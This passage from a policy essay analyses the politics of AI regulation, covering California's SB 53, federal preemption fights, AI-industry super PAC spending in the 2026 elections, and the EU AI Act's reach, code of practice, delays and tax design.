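The largest change for developers is in what the state can punish. SB 1047 would have allowed the state to penalize a company that published an honest safety plan and followed it, if the plan was not good enough. Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements, or departs from its own plan. Victims could still sue under other negligence laws, but SB 53 does not make that easier.

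SB 53 is close to what Anthropic requested in July 2024. As Anthropic had proposed, it has companies write their own safety plans, penalises dishonesty about them, sets the reporting period at 15 days rather than 72 hours, and leaves out the rules for cloud providers. It favours the industry more than Anthropic's proposal did in one respect, because it doesn't make developers share liability for a catastrophe that a poor safety plan contributed to.

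Without the operators' records, California depends on developers and their employees to tell it about large training runs. The November 2026 export rule partly revived the idea of getting information from operators by pressing those abroad to name their customers, but it does not help identify an American developer training a dangerous model in the United States.

### Who accepted SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before Newsom signed it. Its co-founder Jack Clark praised the bill for requiring transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates", The Hill reports. Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, although neither had championed the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. Neither had publicly opposed it either, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts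 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, which cites *Politico*. Both companies still warned against a patchwork of state laws, and New York was working on its own law, the RAISE Act.

OpenAI had also asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they met federal or European standards. SB 53 grants a small part of that request by letting developers follow a federal standard for incident reports if the state designates it as equivalent. The law also stops cities and counties from adding their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

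But several trade groups opposed SB 53, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association also opposed it and urged a veto. Most of these groups had opposed SB 1047 too, and had criticized its rules for cloud providers. SB 53 had no such rules, so they were evidently not the groups' only objection.

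Tech Policy Press notes that some companies that welcomed the law belong to groups that tried to stop it. Such a company can get credit for supporting regulation while its membership fees help fund the opposition. But it may have lost the argument within the group, so membership alone is weak evidence of what it wanted.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but outsiders can check only part of the companies' compliance. They can see whether a developer has published its safety plan. A developer can meet the transparency requirement for a new model by publishing a system card, which large developers already do. But incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027 and will be anonymized.

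It is also unclear whether any developer has relocated because of SB 53. They have little reason to, since the law, like SB 1047, defines developers by what they train rather than where they are based.

### Rules that developers already met

The simplest explanation for the change between 2024 and 2025 is that large developers accept rules they already follow. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety plans similar to those SB 1047 required, and that 16 companies had promised to publish such plans. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have added liability and audits to their existing practices, but accepted SB 53, which mostly left out such additions.

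SB 53 does constrain large AI developers, who could easily abandon a voluntary plan. A large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own plan. It can still weaken the plan, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Wiener had argued that the rules should be binding because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or how much pressure they would face to make a profit.

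Rivalry explains less about who supported or opposed SB 1047. Anthropic said one benefit of the bill was that competitors without safety plans would have to adopt them, which a company hoping to raise its rivals' costs would also want. But OpenAI and Google had safety plans too, and could have gained the same advantage by supporting the bill. Meta had a particular commercial reason to object, because it gave away its models' weights. Musk may have wanted to slow down OpenAI, although he had called for a pause before he had a competing product.

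Anthropic is the best evidence that a company can support regulation out of conviction, since it asked for more liability than the legislature imposed. However, its support for SB 1047 was hesitant and came only after substantial amendments. Public statements of concern were a poor guide to what other companies would do. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A year later, only Anthropic of the three told the governor that SB 1047 was probably worth its costs.

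## Federal preemption and AI companies' election spending

A developer that wants Californian customers has to obey SB 53 wherever it keeps its computers, so moving to Texas would not exempt it. It can ask the California legislature for a lighter law, or it can try to get Congress to override the state's rules. Federal law takes precedence over conflicting state law, a principle called preemption, and Congress can use it to displace the rules of all fifty states at once.

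A company that wins federal preemption stays where it is and changes who decides, as Colombia's landowners did. Hirschman's categories of exit and voice don't quite cover this. The more a company depends on a state's customers, the more it gains from preemption. One success in Washington also saves it from running dozens of campaigns in state capitals.

Companies usually defend preemption on grounds of cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so more than 90 percent of the saving depends on his guess about how much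 state laws slow adoption.

Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, argued on 1 December that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and might drive some services out of states with demanding rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was online safety law, where some rules require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. This difficulty is real, but it has little to do with laws like SB 53, which put most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

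### Ceilings and floors

Preemption can take several forms, and they serve different interests.

| Form | What states may still do | What a developer gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium without a federal standard | Almost nothing | Fewer rules |
| Federal ceiling | Enforce nothing stricter than the federal standard | One rule book, which may be light or strict |
| Federal floor | Go further than the federal standard | Little, because states can keep adding duties |

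A company that only wanted consistent rules would accept a strict federal ceiling, while one that wanted to avoid regulation would prefer the moratorium and oppose a strict ceiling about as hard as it opposes state regulation. Almost every company in this dispute says it wants a "national framework", so the phrase is very weak evidence of which policy a company wants.

### Attempts to override the states

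Congress first considered a moratorium in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the provision. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money from a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

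Even if Butler is right about the law, federal pressure can work before any court rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC says it drops many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

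Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released a draft bill in June that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

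The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53. Under the bill, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases of AI.

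On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so stricter state laws would remain in force. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones. She had not released the full text by the end of November. No federal statute overrides the states' AI safety laws.

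A federal statute preempting state AI laws needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a minority of senators can block it. The industry's campaign strategists sometimes present the filibuster as their protection, because it also lets a minority block a federal safety law. But if Congress does nothing, SB 53 remains in force, so a company that wants to escape it needs Congress to pass preemption.

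### The law that made Alex Bores a target

Like California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report, instead of California's usual 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operated in New York, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training elsewhere. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

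Alex Bores, the Manhattan Democrat who wrote the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, was by then running for Congress. The AI industry's largest campaign group made him its first target. By the middle of 2026 the same group had endorsed the act, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. If the group could accept the law, it presumably attacked Bores to deter other legislators from writing the next one.

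### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It started in August 2025 and works through one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs policy ads and does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in 2025.

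It was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024 and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. Their advertisements mostly avoided mentioning cryptocurrency. Fairshake mainly showed other industries that defeating a few critics could frighten many others.

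Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, Public First has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, $50 million; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, which the network may not spend on elections |
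| Aim | One national framework that does not "unduly constrain or delay" AI development | Transparency and safety duties, with no preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards |
| Raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

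The spending and results come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried just after the election. Leading the Future had the better record mostly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI. Its biggest gamble in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's bills, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's.

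Some of the winning candidates that Leading the Future backed may not advance its goals. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI.

### Why the totals disagree

The $140 million figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and is the combined total the network announced for itself and its affiliates. The main committee's federal filings show much less. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026) reports that the committee had received $76 million by 14 October and paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees. Adding those transfers to the affiliates' advertising would count the same money twice.

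Affiliates that raised their own money, or the nonprofit, may account for some of the missing $64 million. Bloomberg describes the $140 million as committed, so it may also include a second $25 million that the Brockmans planned to give but did not. The filings show that Andreessen, Horowitz, their firm and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the main committee's $76 million.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the Brockmans' total donations at $50 million, twice the figure in the table. The other $25 million went to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Gizmodo (2026).

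On the other side, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80* (2026) dates the group's $80 million total to 30 June. Anthropic announced the second half of its $40 million contribution on 21 July. Unless the June total already included that second half, Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the group's money at the end of June and about 40 percent three weeks later, rather than the half that Scripps News reports.

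Independent counts of campaign spending are also lower than the networks' own. The newsletter HR NEWS (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which counted $50.7 million of direct spending by the two networks in primaries and $8.5 million in the general election up to 26 October. The total, about $59 million, is roughly half of Bloomberg's combined figure. State races such as Donalds's, overheads, advertisements that support no candidate and a late burst of spending could explain some of the difference.

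### Eight million dollars against fifteen

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes how Think Big's early advertisements attacked him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. By February it had turned to a subject that angered Democratic voters more, his past work for Palantir, which has contracts with the immigration authorities. Mailings accused him of hypocrisy. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its immigration work, and pointed out that one of the company's founders was a donor to Leading the Future.

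The network spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to Bloomberg, or $13.2 million, according to a tally based on federal filings. Anthropic's employees had given him $168,500 directly by February, and one of its researchers gave $50,000 to a separate super PAC that supported him.

Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent to 39.1 percent for Micah Lasher, a colleague in the Assembly. The side that spent less on AI politics won, but AI money was only part of the campaign. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million on Lasher, and Hochul and Nadler endorsed him. With Think Big's $8 million, the spending that helped Lasher came to about $18 million, more than Public First spent on Bores.

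Nobody can say whether Bores would have won without the attacks. They may even have helped him by letting him run as the candidate AI billionaires feared. The result mattered less to Leading the Future than the example it set, and the example worked badly. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general elections by late October, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank.

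Fairshake could campaign on other issues because few voters cared about cryptocurrency. But most voters in 2026 expected AI to harm society, so candidates could use the AI industry's attacks on them in their own advertisements.

### Gifts from companies and gifts from executives

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and has no committee for its employees' donations. It describes the Brockmans' gifts as personal. That seems accurate as a matter of accounting, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave advice when Leading the Future was starting up. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company paid anything.

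Many of OpenAI's employees disliked the connection. They challenged Lehane at a tense meeting in May, and the company published its statement on 1 June. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an* that Brockman told employees in September he had no plans to give more, because the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction". OpenAI can't easily leave New York, but its researchers can easily quit, which gives their protests force, as in the exit and voice game.

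Tech workers also organised outside their companies. Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026) describes the Guardrails Alliance as a super PAC of tech workers and unions. It launched in June with $5 million to oppose industry-backed candidates. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, it spent over $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, and both lost.

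Meta, unlike OpenAI, contributed company money. It planned to spend $20 million through a super PAC in California and $45 million through another, the American Technology Excellence Project, on state-level contests. It aimed partly to counter state regulation of AI. A company that can't leave the states' markets and can't be sure federal law will preempt state rules has good reason to influence who sits in the state legislatures.

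The other big cloud providers and the chip designers are mostly missing from this list. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have ordinary corporate PACs, which collect donations from employees and can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. Nvidia has no corporate PAC. These companies gave more openly to the president. According to the Brennan Center, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and Microsoft gave $750,000. Nvidia later gave money towards the ballroom as well.

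The mobility theory roughly predicts this for chip designers, because safety duties on models barely affect them and the export rules they care about are federal. It fits Google, Microsoft and Amazon less well, since they also train models and would have to comply with the same state laws as OpenAI. These three may prefer to work through trade associations such as the CCIA, which can oppose a popular law without naming individual companies. They could also be giving to nonprofits that keep their donors secret, so their absence from the filings does not prove that they spent nothing.

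### Similar assets, opposite sides

OpenAI and Anthropic are about as similar as any two companies in the AI industry. Both are San Francisco developers whose wealth consists mainly of model weights, skilled staff and leased computing capacity. Both sell nationwide and are preparing to go public, and the RAISE Act puts the same duties on both. Yet OpenAI's president paid for the campaign against the act's author, while Anthropic funded an organisation whose super PACs defended him. Mobility can't explain this difference, because it predicts the same position for both companies.

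One could object that their assets do differ, because OpenAI has committed to enormous sites in Texas and Ohio. Scripps News found clusters of Leading the Future's spending in Georgia, New York and Texas, where data-centre development is concentrated. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a campaign-finance watchdog, thought the main driver was candidates' willingness to build data centres or deregulate AI. An interest in data centres could explain some of the spending in Texas and Georgia, but not why the network spent so much in a Manhattan primary opposing a candidate who wrote a law about AI models.

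Rivalry doesn't explain much either, since the RAISE Act burdens both companies. Dependence on government explains somewhat more. Brockman gave as much to Trump's super PAC as to Leading the Future, and OpenAI was building Stargate with the president's support. But the simplest explanation is that founders' donations reflect their own views and friendships. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested in OpenAI and has long argued against state AI laws. Brockman has written that being pro-AI doesn't mean being against regulation, so his views are not entirely clear from his donations.

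The two companies' official positions moved closer during 2026, which also weakens the contrast. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees complained, it withdrew its support and endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits. By September it supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and four more California bills, and was calling for mandatory national safety rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane attributed some of these changes to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

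Lehane calls the approach "reverse federalism," in which states copy one another's safeguards until Congress adopts them nationwide. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes it as a backup plan after the push for an industry-friendly federal law ran into trouble. It gives OpenAI much of what a federal ceiling would have, because a developer can comply with ten nearly identical laws at once. Between 2025 and 2026, the chance of getting preemption changed, as did the mood of OpenAI's employees and of voters, but the mobility of the company's assets did not.

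### Is Anthropic's support for regulation sincere?

Critics say Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit from it. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of trying to capture regulators by spreading fear. Anthropic already publishes safety plans, so a law requiring them would add little to its costs. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. A reputation for caution may also attract customers and employees, as well as investors for its very large upcoming share offering.

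When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February, it answered that effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It added that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so that the rules would not hold back small competitors. The revenue threshold in SB 53 supports that answer where start-ups are concerned, and Anthropic's largest competitors already had their own safety plans.

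By July, Anthropic (2026) was asking for more than transparency, including independent evaluation, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Governments could use that power to stop Anthropic's own releases, so the request is hard to explain as a scheme for profit. But it is only a proposal, and Anthropic has lost only some goodwill in the industry by making it.

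Anthropic's gifts invite suspicion. *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the February donation as money for an election fight. Anthropic said in July that neither of its gifts could be used to influence any candidate's election. Even so, $40 million for public education lets Public First Action spend other donors' money on campaigns, and it doesn't have to name those donors. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC.

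The other charge is that Anthropic doesn't act on its warnings. It tells governments that the most powerful models could cause a catastrophe, yet it keeps building stronger ones. In February 2026 it also dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous.

Anthropic's position can be coherently defended on the grounds that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on, whereas a law would stop them all. A company can therefore keep racing while sincerely asking for a rule that would slow everyone down. Anthropic's July request for a government power to block dangerous models fits that reasoning.

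But a company that had no intention of slowing down could use the same defence. Anthropic's promise to pause alone was useful evidence of conviction because keeping it could have cost the company a great deal of money, but Anthropic gave it up in the same month that it made its first gift to Public First Action. Its support for state laws is better evidence than its critics allow, because those laws are binding and Anthropic opposed the preemption that would have weakened them. However, OpenAI now says it can accept those laws too.

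## Europe's rules on AI sold in its market

Congress could exempt American developers from California's rules but not from Europe's. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, whenever a company offers them in the EU. The text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A company that trains its model in Texas and runs it from Virginia therefore has the same duties as one that trains its model in Paris.

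Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, including stronger cybersecurity. The Act presumes that risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU.

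### Customers who stay where they are

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's power to set standards for companies elsewhere the "Brussels effect". Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, explains that one condition for this effect is that the regulator targets something that can't move away. A company can avoid a burdensome site-based rule by moving its capital elsewhere. It can't avoid a market-based rule this way, because consumers stay where they are and the company has to follow their rules to sell to them.

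The AI Act applies to AI sold in the EU wherever the data centres are, which weakens the threat to move them. A company that dislikes the Act can build its next data centre in Britain instead of Germany, but it would still have all its duties as a provider. Moving would only punish the EU, at the company's own expense. The EU also has few of the world's advanced AI clusters, so companies have little to take away. European governments that want more data centres may still worry about losing future ones.

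The EU's penalties are also harder for companies to ignore than California's, which are capped at $1 million per violation. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion, even if it earned little of that turnover in Europe.

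The Commission's ability to use these powers well is less certain. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). On 24 August its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose a systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

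### Withholding, delaying and staying under the threshold

A developer can still avoid these rules by not selling in the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing the EU's competition rules. Neither dispute was mainly about the AI Act, but both companies showed that a large firm will sometimes withhold a product from a market of 450 million people.

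Delaying a release in Europe costs a company less than leaving the market entirely, because it loses only some months of sales. A delay can also give the company bargaining power if European businesses complain that their American competitors have better software. But a company that stays away leaves its customers to competitors, so a threat to stay away is strongest when several developers make it together.

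In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for less obvious ways to follow the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. A developer could train a large model, then use its outputs to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well but takes fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, a technique called distillation. It could also spread training across many devices, which makes the total computation hard to measure. Either method could still fail, because the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

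Companies might also try to avoid the Act by having a person outside the EU make decisions based on an AI system's output. Suppose a bank's AI system in New York scores loan applications from Spain, and an employee in New York makes the final decision. The bank could argue that only the employee's decision reached the EU. The Act's drafters anticipated something like this and covered foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, but a court might have to decide whether that includes the bank's system.

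The location of the computers still matters for copyright. Lawyers disagree about whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU, so a developer may be able to reduce its copyright duties by training abroad. Most of the largest training runs already take place outside Europe.

Because the Act was new, Yew and colleagues had little evidence of companies doing any of this and relied largely on examples from other fields. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. The developer of a frontier model would hardly restructure its training to save €400,000. It would have more reason to do so to avoid outside scrutiny or a fine of 3 percent of turnover.

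### Who signed the code of practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice explaining how to meet them. It published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses is still bound by the Act and has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

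Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists 26 early signatories. A later version of the list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has 21 full signatories and xAI, which signed one chapter. It does not include Meta, Nvidia (which also releases models) or large Chinese developers such as Alibaba.

| Firm | What it signed | Reasons it gave |
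| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Whole code | The code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| OpenAI | Whole code | It wants Europeans to share in the benefits of AI |
| Google | Whole code | It wants Europeans to have good AI tools, though it fears the rules will slow AI in Europe |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral | Whole code | No detailed public case; signing brings legal certainty and less paperwork |
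| xAI | Safety and security only | It supports AI safety but considers the other chapters harmful |
| Meta | Nothing | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

The companies also had practical reasons to sign. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, since a company chooses less freely when refusing brings closer attention from the regulator.

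Google and Meta both own data centres around the world and earn most of their money from advertising, yet only Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the ability to move computing elsewhere doesn't explain who signed. The difference may be that Google sells access to its models through a cloud business with many European corporate customers, who want a supplier in good standing with the regulator. Meta has no such business, and it had built its strategy on giving model weights away. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is consistent with Elon Musk's earlier support for California's SB 1047 on safety grounds. This choice also spared xAI from the copyright commitments, so both Musk's stated views and the company's interests favoured it.

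### Who asked for a delay, and who got one

Until July 2025 large American technology companies did most of the lobbying against the Act, although many European executives had also opposed the proposal in 2023. Euronews (2025) reported that the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the chipmaking-equipment firm ASML, Siemens and the French model developer Mistral, then asked for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or lending. Mistral signed the code of practice within a month of asking for the pause, so it evidently found the rules acceptable even though it wanted to postpone them.

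heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* names Airbus and Lufthansa among the other signatories. Such companies mostly use AI and own little of the compute behind it. A pause in the rules for high-risk uses would help them directly.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposal with the industry's requests. Meta wanted the Commission to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement. The trade groups CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted at least 12 months to prepare after the relevant guidance or technical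 standards came out. The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement of the rules to delays by standards bodies in writing the technical standards that companies need for compliance, and by national governments in setting up their authorities. Both delays were real, and companies can hardly comply with standards that haven't been written. Lobbying and the missing standards were both pressures to postpone the rules, so similarities between the final text and lobbyists' letters can't show how much each contributed. The legislators also chose fixed dates instead of tying the rules to the publication of standards, as the industry had wanted.

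| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and disclosing deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | In force, and since 2 December also for systems on the market before August |
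| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December |
| Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Delayed to December 2027 |
| Duties on AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Delayed to August 2028 |

These dates come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and, for the newest bans, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The delays mainly benefit companies that build or use AI for particular tasks. Developers of general-purpose models got no postponement of their main duties, which began on schedule a month after the European companies' letter. The new bans add to their obligations. A general image generator can be illegal if users can foreseeably make the banned images with it and it lacks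 adequate safeguards (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). The largest concession therefore went to companies other than the owners of most of the compute, who spent heavily on lobbying.

### Taxing the building or the customer

Taxes illustrate the difference between rules based on where computing takes place and rules based on where AI is sold. Faivre and Cen warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a tax on electricity or water may lead AI companies to look for the lowest rates and move their computing abroad. They also consider taxing the consumption of AI services.

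Suppose a company earns €1,000 million a year from AI services used in Europe. Its computing costs €600 million if it builds a data centre in Europe or €620 million if it builds elsewhere, and its other costs are €250 million. (All figures are invented.) One government proposal would tax computing done in Europe at 5 percent, and another would tax sales of AI services to European users at 3 percent. Either tax would cost the company €30 million if it built in Europe.

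| Yearly result, in € million | No tax | Data-centre tax of 5% | Service tax of 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit if it computes in Europe | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| Profit if it computes abroad | 130 | 130 | 100 |
| Profit if it stops selling in Europe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What the company does | Builds in Europe | Builds abroad | Builds in Europe |
| Tax collected | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The government collects nothing from the data-centre tax because the company can avoid it by building abroad for only €20 million more. The company would do so at any rate above 3.3 percent, which is again Boix's limit σ. Building abroad would not avoid the service tax, so it would only add €20 million to the company's costs. To escape that tax, the company would have to give up its European customers, which it would not do until the rate reached 15 percent.

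A company with an existing data centre would accept a higher tax rather than move, at least until it had to replace the chips. Ohio's regulators have given companies a reason to stay longer. For up to 12 years, large data centres there must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they contract for, even if they use less.

A data-centre tax is easy to calculate because utilities already meter electricity and water, and it encourages companies to use less of both. If residents want relief from a strained grid, the tax succeeds when the data centre goes elsewhere, even though it raises no money. It is a poor way to pay for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, because those workers may live in a country with no data centres.

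A service tax has different problems. Officials would have to decide what counts as an AI service, which is hard when a search engine puts an AI summary above its ordinary results. Many people use chatbots for free, so there is no sale to tax. A multinational company might buy its AI through an American subsidiary and use it in Europe. Companies would probably pass part of the tax on to customers, and European developers would pay it too. The tax would also not help people living near a data centre that serves customers elsewhere.

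American companies can also respond to a service tax by asking Washington for help. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Taxing companies where they sell can stop them from avoiding the tax by moving their computers, but a government must still be willing to keep the tax when the companies' home country threatens tariffs.

### Does regulation drive AI away?

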